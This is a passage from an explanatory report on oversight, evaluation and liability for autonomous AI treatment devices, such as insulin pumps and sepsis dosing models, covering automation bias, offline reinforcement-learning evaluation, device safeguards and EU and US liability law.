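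*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study of diagnosis by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check.

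That last point means the strict view could still be partly right. In all these experiments, people saw a summary of why an opaque system had produced its answer. None gave them a rule they could work through themselves, like the dose calculator's sum of 6 + 2 = 8 units. Such a rule may be easier to challenge, because the user can find the wrong number in it. The experiments give good reason to doubt explanations of opaque models, but they don't show whether a transparent rule would work better.

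### Losing the skill to take over

COCIR warned that automation can lead to loss of skill. The best-known recent evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published it in August 2025 as *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, according to UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*.

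The researchers compared examinations that doctors performed without AI, before and after their hospitals introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 endoscopists, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Omer Ahmad, a University College London doctor who wasn't involved, described the study as the "first real-world clinical evidence" of such a loss of skill, Healthcare in Europe reported.

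The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Nineteen doctors are also too few to represent the profession. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later Norwegian trial, notes in its introduction that there is still little evidence on whether using the software makes doctors better or worse over time.

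Budzyń's team measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they caught its mistakes. For treatment devices, the study is therefore most relevant when automatic control stops and a person has to take over. A nurse who hasn't set an insulin dose for a year could have more trouble then than an endoscopist, who still performs every examination herself. But the nurse may be able to follow a simple written protocol until a specialist arrives. Researchers would have to test nurses before and after a year of automatic dosing to find out how much skill they lose.

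### What has been shown to help

The design measure with the best evidence is showing people how reliable the advice is likely to be. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

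The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The ratings came from three other language models. A pump maker could likewise have separate models rate each dose, but models trained on the same flawed data might show a green light for a dangerous dose. The trial also involved diagnosis, and nobody had to notice the light while busy with another patient.

The form of advice also mattered in the sepsis experiment. A single recommendation worked better than a list of options to avoid, although the researchers had hoped that such a list, or a display of several options, would leave physicians more room for their own judgement. Several physicians complained about conflicting options, so a pump that displays all its candidate doses might confuse its user instead of helping her choose.

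Forced pauses have mostly been recommended rather than tested. In one version, a doctor must record her own decision before she sees the computer's. Studies by Festor and colleagues and by Chanda and colleagues both used this order, but neither compared it with showing the advice first, so their results can't show whether it helps. Recording a decision first would be impractical for 144 decisions an hour, but it might suit a rare, large dose if the delay itself did no harm.

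Training is widely recommended, but there is little direct evidence that it helps. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing could have prevented the nurse from talking doctors into unsafe treatment, and Dennstädt and colleagues tell hospitals to start training programmes now, but neither team tested training. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so we don't know whether they would have done worse without the course. It does show that completing training is weak evidence that someone will supervise AI well, and the same is presumably true of the awareness of automation bias that the AI Act requires.

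None of these experiments compared different alarms or different ways of handing control back to a person. FDA's advice on both is sensible and manufacturers should follow it, but they still have to show that their own designs work. Useful alarms are harder to design when errors are rare. Suppose an alarm sounds for 90% of a model's wrong choices and 5% of its good ones. With a 1% error rate, the nurse with 12 patients would hear about eight alarms an hour, and about seven of them would be false. After a few nights, she might well start silencing alarms without checking them.

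### Poor supervisors or poor conditions?

There is a strong case that people are poor supervisors. Physicians saw 60 results in a row and still believed labels that meant nothing. Physicians with 20 hours of training followed bad advice that they didn't have to read. Experience only partly protected the radiologists, and time spent supervising may wear down the skills that a supervisor needs. If that is right, a manufacturer should not rely on human intervention, though it may occasionally help, and should put its effort into dose limits and fallback modes.

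But people have often had to supervise under poor conditions. The physicians who believed the false labels had no other information about their patients. Doctors in the simulated ward, who had a chart, a monitor and enough time, stopped most of the dangerous treatments. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists usually noticed when a language model had invented facts, and that the two together made fewer errors overall. Displaying the system's confidence improved diagnosis in a randomised trial. If poor conditions are the problem, hospitals and manufacturers should give supervisors fewer patients, better information and finer controls before concluding that people can't supervise these devices.

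The second reading seems more accurate for a doctor judging one important decision, such as whether to start a powerful drug. The first is more convincing for a nurse who has to pick out one bad dose among hundreds of routine ones, because better displays don't give her more time to check them. A hospital could assign fewer patients to each nurse, but it would then lose much of the saving expected from automatic treatment.

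Conditions are harder to improve at home. These experiments all tested doctors who were awake, but a patient or parent may be asleep when the device makes a wrong choice. An alarm has to wake them before any display or training can help.

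## Can a trained model's choices be tested and limited beforehand?

If the person who should catch a wrong dose is asleep, the dose has to be acceptable before the pump delivers it. A manufacturer can try to ensure this by testing the model and limiting what it can do. Limits work on a trained model much as they do on other software. Testing is harder because old records show only how patients did on the treatment they received, and a new model matters mostly when it would have chosen a different treatment.

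A program that selects treatment is harder to test on old records than one that looks for cancer in mammograms. Researchers can test the mammogram program fairly easily by running it on 10,000 images from women whose later diagnoses they know and counting its mistakes. Treatment records show only what happened after the treatment each patient received. If a patient received 8 units of insulin and the model would have given 6.5, nobody knows what her glucose would have been after 6.5 units.

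Comparing her with patients who did receive the smaller dose can mislead, because doctors choose doses for reasons. In this invented example, a drug lowers the risk of death by a fifth in both severe and mild illness:

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Mild illness | 8 of 200 (4%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
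| Everyone | 328 of 1,000 (32.8%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

When all patients are counted together, those given the drug are more than twice as likely to die, because doctors gave it mostly to the sickest. Statisticians call this confounding. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) explains that researchers can correct for it only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. No statistical test can confirm that they do, so someone who knows the disease has to judge.

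### How the AI Clinician chose a dose

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from records is the AI Clinician, which recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital and tested it on about 79,000 admissions at 128 other US hospitals.

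The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps, each with 48 pieces of information, such as blood pressure, age and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the patients' data at each step into 750 groups, called states, and the model treated all patients in the same state alike. The model had five choices each for fluid and vasopressors (none, or one of four dose ranges), which made 25 combinations.

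Reinforcement learning then attached a value to each combination in each state. The model earned 100 points if a patient survived for 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died. From the records, it counted how often each combination led from one state to another, and it used those counts to work out which choices led towards survival. Suppose treatment A takes 70% of patients to a state worth 60 points and 30% to a state worth −20, while treatment B takes everyone to a state worth 40. The model slightly discounts later rewards, by 1% a step:

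value of A = 0.99 × (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (−20)) = 35.6

value of B = 0.99 × 40 = 39.6

The program would recommend B. The values of later states depend on the choices made there, so the program repeats the calculation until its recommendations stop changing.

Komorowski's team built 500 versions of the model and kept the one with the highest cautious estimate of its score. On the other hospitals' records, it scored 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. If we ignore the discount, those scores correspond to death rates of roughly 8% and 22%. The researchers noted that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years, so such a large estimated fall in deaths should have made readers suspicious.

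### Few patients follow the model all the way

The score came from a form of importance weighting, which estimates how patients would do under the model by giving more weight to those whose doctors happened to treat them as the model would have. For a patient with T steps, the weight is:

w = (p₁ ÷ q₁) × (p₂ ÷ q₂) × … × (p_T ÷ q_T)

Here p is the probability that the model would choose the treatment that the patient actually received at that step, and q is the probability that clinicians would choose it. The estimated value of the model is the average of weight times outcome over all N patients:

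V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) ÷ N

R is a score for the patient's outcome, such as 100 for survival and −100 for death. The AI Clinician's developers used a variant that also adjusts for the size of the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it.

Suppose the model picks one treatment at each of ten steps, and clinicians choose the same one half the time. The chance that a patient's record matches the model's choices at all ten steps is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Each matching record gets a weight of (1 ÷ 0.5)¹⁰ = 1,024, and all the others get zero. Out of 10,240 patients, about ten would count toward the estimate. If two of those ten died, the estimated death rate would be 20%, and one more death would raise it to 30%.

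Komorowski's team reduced this problem by treating the model as if it chose its preferred treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 the rest of the time. Records that depart from the model's preference then get a small weight instead of none. In the ten-step example, if clinicians spread the other half of their choices evenly over those 24 treatments, a record with one departure gets about a hundredth of the weight of a record with none. There are ten times as many records with one departure, so together they add only about a tenth to the total weight.

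Gottesman's team measured the problem with a similar sepsis model and records from the same Boston hospital. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for the whole group. Even with a policy of always choosing the clinicians' most common treatment, only 167 patients would have had a weight above zero.

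One of the estimates ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all others. The only patients whose treatment matched that policy were those who had received neither, and they were mostly less ill. Komorowski, Celi and their colleague Aldo Faisal co-wrote that paper, which appeared a few months before their article on the AI Clinician, so they knew such estimates could fail.

### Criticism of the AI Clinician

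As a second piece of evidence, the AI Clinician's developers showed that patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate, and that deaths rose as the gap widened in either direction. But Gottesman and colleagues had drawn the same kind of graph for their own model, for random doses and for no treatment, and all three curves were similar. For vasopressors, they couldn't tell the three curves apart. Very sick patients receive very large doses, which are far from almost any recommendation, so the graph can make a useless policy look good.

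Recommendations can also depend on arbitrary choices made during training. When Gottesman's team repeated the clustering into 100 groups from different random starting points, the new versions agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. A hospital would have trouble defending a dose that might have been different with another random starting point.

A model of this kind may also do worst with the sickest patients. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a 2019 critique that the usual treatments for severely ill patients have poor results because those patients often die, while a rare treatment can look excellent because a few people survived it. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) adds that a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could get a misleadingly high score. Doctors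 almost never do that, so the records contain few of the deaths that would lower the policy's score.

The AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied to one group of critics, Jeter and colleagues, in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that the critics had tested their own model on a much smaller set of patients. The developers had also prevented the AI Clinician from recommending treatments that doctors hardly ever used. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. The restriction rules out the most extreme advice, but 5% is still little evidence. If doctors match the model 5% of the time at each of two steps, only one patient in 400 receives the recommended treatment at both.

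The reply did answer one criticism well, that the AI Clinician had simply learned to leave patients untreated. It recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. The developers also described it as "nowhere near ready as a medical device" that could directly recommend doses, and said they had never claimed otherwise. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that later sepsis models relied on the same kind of evaluation, so there were still no reliable measures of their performance.

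### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

A more recent study, known as OVISS, gave the model a much simpler choice. Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure is dangerously low, usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning model to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They developed the rule using data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and checked it on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

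| In the 227 other hospitals | Clinicians | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

When doctors acted as the model would have, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (plausible range 9% to 27%). The model also did better on the importance-weighted score. Because it chooses between two options instead of 25, many more records match its choices. Results from so many hospitals are also more convincing than results from one.

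But the model would have given vasopressin to more than half of these patients against their doctors' decision. Even among the 2,362 patients for whom the model and the doctors both chose to start it, only 14% received it in the hour the model recommended. The study still had to infer a great deal about care that patients didn't get.

The link with survival was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or gave every part of the model's reward equal weight. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole benefit if it made both following the rule and surviving about one and a half times as likely. Kalimouttou's team suggests that close monitoring could be such a factor, because early vasopressin may be a sign that staff were watching the patient closely.

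Other clinicians have been cautious. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, compares OVISS with pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs, which found a 5% lower risk of death that could easily be due to chance. OVISS found more benefit than those trials suggest, although the guide accepts that better timing might explain some of the extra benefit. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, attributes survival mainly to how ill patients were when they started the drug, not to exact timing. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians.

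A randomised trial now under way may settle part of the question. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho are switching between two policies. One recommends vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors is still low, and the other recommends it only when that dose is four times as high. The recommendation depends on the hospital's current policy rather than the patient's condition, which removes most of the confounding. Doctors may still depart from the recommendation. The main measure is deaths within 28 days.

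If the early policy saves lives, OVISS was probably right about the direction of change. But the trial won't test the model, because both policies are simple fixed rules. To show that the model adds something, researchers would have to compare its advice with the better of the two policies. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the OVISS researchers plan to use their model in clinical settings, and Kalimouttou's team says that randomised trials are needed before bedside use.

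### A gain that disappeared in stroke patients

The preprint *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how an apparent improvement can come from the way researchers score success. Rhee trained models on data from 44,894 Korean stroke patients to choose drugs that prevent clots. Importance weighting was useless because the effective sample was 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people. Rhee instead trained a separate model to predict how patients would do under the new policy.

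The models' reward depended mainly on how disabled patients were after three months. By that measure, the main model seemed to outperform the doctors by 0.0069 points, on a scale where one grade of disability is worth about 0.17. Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the gain to 0.0101, and chance alone would produce a result that strong only about twice in 10,000 tries. But three-month disability depends heavily on how severe the stroke was at first. After Rhee adjusted the reward for each patient's expected recovery, the gain fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance.

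A standard check had missed the problem. It estimates how strong an unrecorded influence on treatment and outcome would have to be to explain the result, and that threshold was reassuringly high. But the check couldn't detect this distortion, because it came from severity that the registry had recorded and entered through the reward. Rhee works for a medical AI company, the study uses one country's registry, and the adjustment might also have removed some real benefit. Still, the study is a good reason to ask any manufacturer whether its model's advantage holds under a different scoring method.

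Insulin models are easier to test than models for sepsis or stroke, because glucose responds within hours. If researchers score each meal dose by the user's glucose three hours later, a record has to match the model for only one choice. If doctors or patients match the model half the time, half the records would count, instead of the one in 1,024 that would match for ten choices in a row. Confounding remains, since a woman may have taken less insulin because she had been running, which can also lower glucose. Researchers can also learn little from records about severe lows, which are rare. But a manufacturer can learn a good deal from records before it starts a trial, and the trial can give results in weeks.

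### What each limit catches

A model that does well on average can still make a terrible choice for one patient, so manufacturers also limit what it can do.

| Safeguard | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard dose limit | A huge dose, whatever caused it | A smaller dose that is wrong for this patient, or too little treatment |
| Rule-based check on each output | A dose far from what an accepted formula gives | A false reading that misleads the model and the formula alike |
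| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | A patient or situation unlike the training data | A false reading that looks ordinary, or a fact nobody recorded |
| Fallback mode | A lost sensor, a crash or another fault that the device detects | A fault that it doesn't detect |
| Simulated patients, before release | Bad choices in situations that the simulator can reproduce | Effects that its designers left out |

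The main difficulty with a dose limit is deciding where to set it. A cap of 10 units does little to protect a child who needs 2 and leaves a man who needs 15 with high glucose after every dinner. A clinician can set the cap for each patient, but then has to remember to change it as a child grows.

To set a rule-based check, the manufacturer must decide how far to trust the model. In the dinner example, the formula gave 8 units and the model 6.5. If the pump blocks any dose more than 30% away from the formula's, it will allow doses between 5.6 and 10.4 units. It will stop a mistaken dose of 14 units, but also a dose of 5 units that would have been right after a very long run. Narrowing the range makes the pump safer but the model less useful, and at zero width the pump could deliver only the formula's dose.

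As a related safeguard, the AI Clinician could not choose rarely used treatments. Gottesman's team also recommends this limit for models trained on patient records. It prevents a model from making choices that nobody can evaluate, but not from giving a common treatment to the wrong patient.

A system that checks for unfamiliar inputs might detect that a user's insulin needs have changed in a way the training data didn't cover, perhaps because she is pregnant. To be useful, it must raise few false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 288 readings a sensor takes each day, the pump will leave automatic control unnecessarily about three times a day. The fallback treatment must also be safe. A fixed background insulin rate that was right last year may be too high for a user who has since lost 10 kilograms.

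Engineers can use simulated patients to test dangerous situations without hurting anyone, but a simulation that reproduces past results can still be wrong about a new treatment. Komorowski's team generated 2.5 million artificial patient histories under the doctors' own treatment choices, and the predicted death rate was 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%. That is a useful check, but it doesn't show how patients would have done under the AI Clinician's choices. When Gottesman's team used its simulation to score the policy learned from the same data, the result implied that no patients would die.

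Together these safeguards are good at stopping large errors and handling faults that the device can recognise. They do much less to prevent small errors that the model repeats every day. Limits can therefore justify running a trial, or letting a user sleep while a well-tested model works, but they can't replace evidence that the model's ordinary choices are good.

### Changing a model after approval

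Manufacturers usually want to improve a model after testing one version of it. In December 2022, the US Congress allowed them to do this without a new application for every significant change. They can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device and, if FDA authorises the plan, make the changes it describes.

FDA's nonbinding guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. In the 2024 version, which this one replaced, FDA asked manufacturers to set the pass marks for each change in advance. The test data should be new to the model and generally come from different places than the training data.

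For an insulin pump, the plan might let the company retrain the model every month on new users' data. The company would have to test each version on records from 2,000 people whose data it hadn't used for training. Time in range would have to be at least as high as before, with no more than a small increase in low glucose. If the company later wanted to offer the pump to pregnant women, the plan wouldn't cover that. Some changes still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

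The pass mark needs care. Suppose users spend 2% of their time with low glucose, and each monthly version may add up to 0.2 percentage points compared with the version before:

time with low glucose after a year = 2% + 12 × 0.2% = 4.4%

All twelve updates would pass, even though the time with low glucose had more than doubled. The company can avoid this by comparing every version with the one FDA originally authorised. FDA takes a similar precaution when another company claims its new device is equivalent to an older one with a change plan. That company must compare its device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan.

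The 2024 guidance also covered continuous learning, so a US manufacturer may propose a pump that keeps learning, but showing that the plan is safe will be harder. If the pump adapts separately to each of 50,000 users, there will soon be 50,000 different models. Engineers can test the procedure that produces these models and put fixed limits around all of them, but they can't examine each one.

One user's data also provides little evidence about rare harm. If severe lows occur 15 times per 100 person-years, the average user will have one about every seven years. That is too long to wait to learn whether a pump's update to itself was dangerous, so the pump has to rely on more common signs, such as mild lows, on the assumption that they predict severe ones.

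Learning from records that the model itself creates raises a further problem. Once a pump always gives 6.5 units for a certain dinner, it stops collecting evidence about what 8 units would do. In the weighting formula, q becomes zero for every other dose, and no calculation can recover the missing information. Hospital records are messy because doctors are inconsistent, but that inconsistency makes it possible to compare treatments. A pump could deliberately vary its doses within a narrow safe range, but its users would be taking part in a continuous experiment and should be asked for their consent.

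A locked model with occasional updates seems better than continuous learning for most devices that deliver treatment unsupervised. The maker can test each version properly and return everyone to the previous version if something goes wrong. Continuous learning is easier to justify where patients differ greatly, errors do little harm and the device can detect the results quickly.

### What a faulty glucose sensor shows

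Some failures appear only after a device is in use. On 24 November 2025, Abbott Diabetes Care wrote to customers about certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensors that could show glucose as lower than it was. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* (2025) put the number of affected sensors at about 3 million.

According to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, people who trusted these readings over a long period might eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. FDA gave the recall its most serious classification that February. HealthDay reported that about 60 of the injuries known in early December happened in the United States. Abbott said none of the deaths did, according to NTD's *7 Deaths Potentially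 Linked to Faulty Glucose Sensors* (2025).

AARP's *FDA Warns Public About Defective Glucose Monitors* credits the manufacturer, Abbott, with finding the fault, and NTD attributes the discovery to the company's internal testing. A single user would have had trouble telling whether odd readings came from a defective batch or a real change in glucose. A finger-prick meter could reveal a false reading, however, and FDA's notice repeats Abbott's advice to use one whenever the sensor's readings don't match symptoms or expectations.

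Some of these sensors send their readings to insulin pumps, where a false low can mislead a good dosing rule. Suppose a woman's glucose is really 13.0 mmol/L, but her sensor shows 5.0. With a target of 6.0 and one unit for every 2.0 above it, she needs:

correct dose = (13.0 − 6.0) ÷ 2.0 = 3.5 units

The pump calculates that she is already below target and gives no correction dose. A dose limit doesn't help, because the error leads to too little insulin. A rule-based check would give the same result as the model, since both use the same reading, and 5.0 is too ordinary to be flagged as unfamiliar. Nothing triggers the pump's fallback mode either. An occasional finger-prick test or a second sensor from a different batch would catch this error.

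This recall was for a sensor fault, and the 2015 SEDASYS recall was for plastic that cleaning had damaged. Neither involved a bad choice by a trained model, but two recalls can't show that such choices are rare. Few trained models deliver treatment without a person's approval, so there has been little opportunity for these failures.

Recalls also work better for faults that someone can identify. A company can test a batch of sensors and find that they read too low. If a model gives a woman 8 units of insulin when 6.5 would have been better, she may blame the dinner or her carbohydrate count and never report it. Even if she does, an investigator would need the glucose readings, the model version and the doses the model considered to work out whether the choice was unreasonable at the time.

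Incident reports also don't give rates of harm. Dividing 860 injuries by 3 million sensors gives about 3 per 10,000, but that figure means little because one person uses many sensors in a year, some people who were harmed never report it, and some of the reported injuries may have had another cause. Publicity can also affect the count. The Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT* lists 736 serious injuries as of 14 November 2025, before Abbott wrote to its customers, so the total rose by 124 in less than eight weeks. Some of those people may have been injured earlier and linked the injury to the sensor only after hearing about the recall.

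## Who answers for a wrong treatment?

Even with a complete record of what the pump did, people can disagree about who should answer for a bad dose. In an invented case, a hospital pump with a trained model gives 5 units of insulin at two in the morning to a 74-year-old man whose kidneys are failing. His body clears insulin slowly, so most of his evening dose is still acting, and 1 unit would have been enough. The screen shows "5 units" and "automatic mode normal". Hospital policy names the night nurse as supervisor of all 12 pumps on the ward, but she is helping another patient. When the low-glucose alarm sounds at 2:50, she reaches him within four minutes and gives him glucose through a drip, but he has already had a seizure, which leaves him with lasting memory loss.

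### What each party owed the patient

The manufacturer owed him a pump that was safe for the people likely to wear it, and many hospital patients have failing kidneys. If the pump's training data included few such patients, the manufacturer could have blocked automatic mode for them, lowered the dose cap, or at least warned hospitals clearly. If nurses in its own usability tests noticed doses like this one in only 4 of 20 runs, it also had good reason to know that requiring a nurse to supervise would not protect many patients.

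The hospital decided how many pumps one nurse would watch, how much training she got and whether to use automatic mode at night. The prescriber ordered that mode and was responsible for judging whether it suited the man. If the manual said that nobody had tested the pump in patients with kidney failure, and the prescriber had his blood results, she may have made the clearest individual mistake. If the manual didn't mention it, she had much less reason to suspect a problem.

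The nurse responded to alarms, reported odd behaviour and gave the right emergency treatment, as she was required to. She couldn't have reviewed every decision made by 12 pumps. Her responsibility would be different if she had silenced the alarm and gone back to her paperwork.

### Blame that lands on the nearest person

This nurse may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator, who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares such operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that they protect the technology. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

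The nurse could be blamed here without anyone lying. The manufacturer can cite its manual and the hospital its policy, and both documents make her responsible. If the hospital disciplines her and closes the case, another nurse will still have to watch the same 12 pumps the next night.

Defenders of named supervisors reply that without a named person, nobody has a reason to watch. When the whole ward is responsible for an alarm, it may ring longer because each nurse assumes another will go. A named nurse also has a reason to object to an unsafe workload beforehand. If she must answer for 12 pumps, she can tell her manager that she can safely watch only four, though that helps only if the manager listens.

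But that doesn't justify holding her responsible for everything. If 16 out of 20 careful nurses would have missed the wrong dose, punishing this one won't help the next one catch it. A fairer arrangement would hold several people responsible, each for something they control. The nurse would answer for alarms, a senior clinician for the number of pumps per nurse, and an executive at the manufacturer for the model.

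### European law after December 2026

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets an injured person claim against a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive explicitly treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, so an older pump stays under the 1985 directive.

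A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, and how any ability to keep learning affects the product. A manufacturer that still controls a pump's updates can't escape liability by showing that the model was safe when it left the factory.

The rules on evidence matter most for a trained model, because the manufacturer holds nearly all the evidence. Once the man has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the pump did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies to devices, a pump that nobody could effectively oversee might trigger this presumption. If the technology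 is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the man only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

Under the directive, the nurse's failure to act, if there was one, also does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. Suppose the damage is worth €300,000, and a court finds the manufacturer 70% responsible and the hospital 30%. The patient can collect the full amount from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover €90,000 from the hospital under national law.

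A patient's own fault, however, can reduce his compensation. At home, where the patient supervises the pump, a company could argue that he slept through an alarm or ignored a warning, and he could then take the blame for the pump's failure.

Manufacturers have a further defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict it. The defence would be weak for a company that never tested its pump on people with kidney disease.

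Claims against the hospital, the nurse or the prescriber mostly depend on national rules about fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, with its own disclosure rules and a presumption that the defendant's fault caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The man may therefore find it easier to sue the manufacturer than the hospital, even if poor staffing did more to cause his injury.

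### American law and the route to market

In the United States, state law governs most of these claims. The man could sue the manufacturer over the pump's design or its warnings. Courts have disagreed about whether software alone is a product, but there is less doubt that a pump with a model inside it is one. In most states, the manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber, so the manual's sentence about kidney failure matters to both the manufacturer and the prescriber.

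In a malpractice case, a court would compare the nurse and the prescriber with reasonably competent colleagues, and the hospital would usually be liable for its employees' negligence. The standard of competence can change as devices improve. Tambone and colleagues use the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which people can reasonably expect professionals to consider a validated AI tool. If automatic pumps prove clearly safer, doctors may eventually have to explain a decision to dose by hand.

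Federal approval can block part of a patient's case against a manufacturer. In 1976, Congress barred states from imposing requirements on devices that differ from, or add to, federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this stops many state-law claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Claims that a company broke FDA requirements can still proceed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a device that reached the market because its manufacturer showed it was equivalent to an older one.

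SEDASYS had premarket approval, while new insulin controllers can usually reach the market by showing equivalence to an existing device. A patient over-sedated by SEDASYS might therefore have found it harder to sue the manufacturer than a patient harmed by one of these insulin controllers would. Defence lawyers could still argue that FDA's special controls for insulin controllers override some claims under state law.

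None of this protects the nurse, the prescriber or the hospital. If the claim against the manufacturer fails, the patient's lawyers have more reason to pursue them, so federal law can shift blame towards those who provide the care.

### Treating the device like a clinician

Some researchers would regulate autonomous systems more like staff. Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, base their model on the rules for nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe. Massachusetts lets them practise independently, Arkansas requires an agreement with a collaborating physician, and Florida requires a supervising physician. Under the proposal, the FDA would assign each autonomous product to one of these three arrangements, and only the lowest-risk products would work independently.

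For the others, physicians in the same specialty, trained to oversee the product and working where it is used, would sign a written protocol stating how they oversee it and which functions are switched on. After complaints, a regulator could revoke the protocol and, if necessary, the physician's authority to sign another. In the pump case, an investigator could check the next morning whether the protocol allowed automatic mode in patients with kidney failure. This would focus the investigation on a decision someone made during the day, with time to think.

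Morrell and colleagues cite evidence that independent nurse practitioners improve access to care without lowering its quality, and they expect autonomous AI to bring similar benefits. That is an assumption, because good results from trained nurses are little evidence of how a new dosing model will perform. They also assume that a physician will be available wherever most products are used, which is more realistic in a hospital than in a patient's home.

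The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, lists a physician-style licence for AI among its long-term options. Under this option, FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle later enforcement. The physician Eric Bressman has also called for AI licensure, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

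A licence influences a doctor partly because she fears losing it. That threat can't deter a pump, so the penalty has to fall on its manufacturer. But suspending a model would have a much wider effect than suspending a doctor, because it could stop 10,000 pumps overnight. That would be useful if the model were dangerous, provided that every pump had a safe fallback mode.

Federal law generally requires a prescription to come from a practitioner whom a state has licensed to prescribe. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill introduced in Congress by Representative David Schweikert, would let an AI system count as that practitioner if the state authorised it to prescribe the drug and FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. The bill doesn't settle who would pay for a mistake. If the system had premarket approval, a patient might have no human prescriber to sue and only a narrow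 claim against the manufacturer. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the term ends in January 2027.

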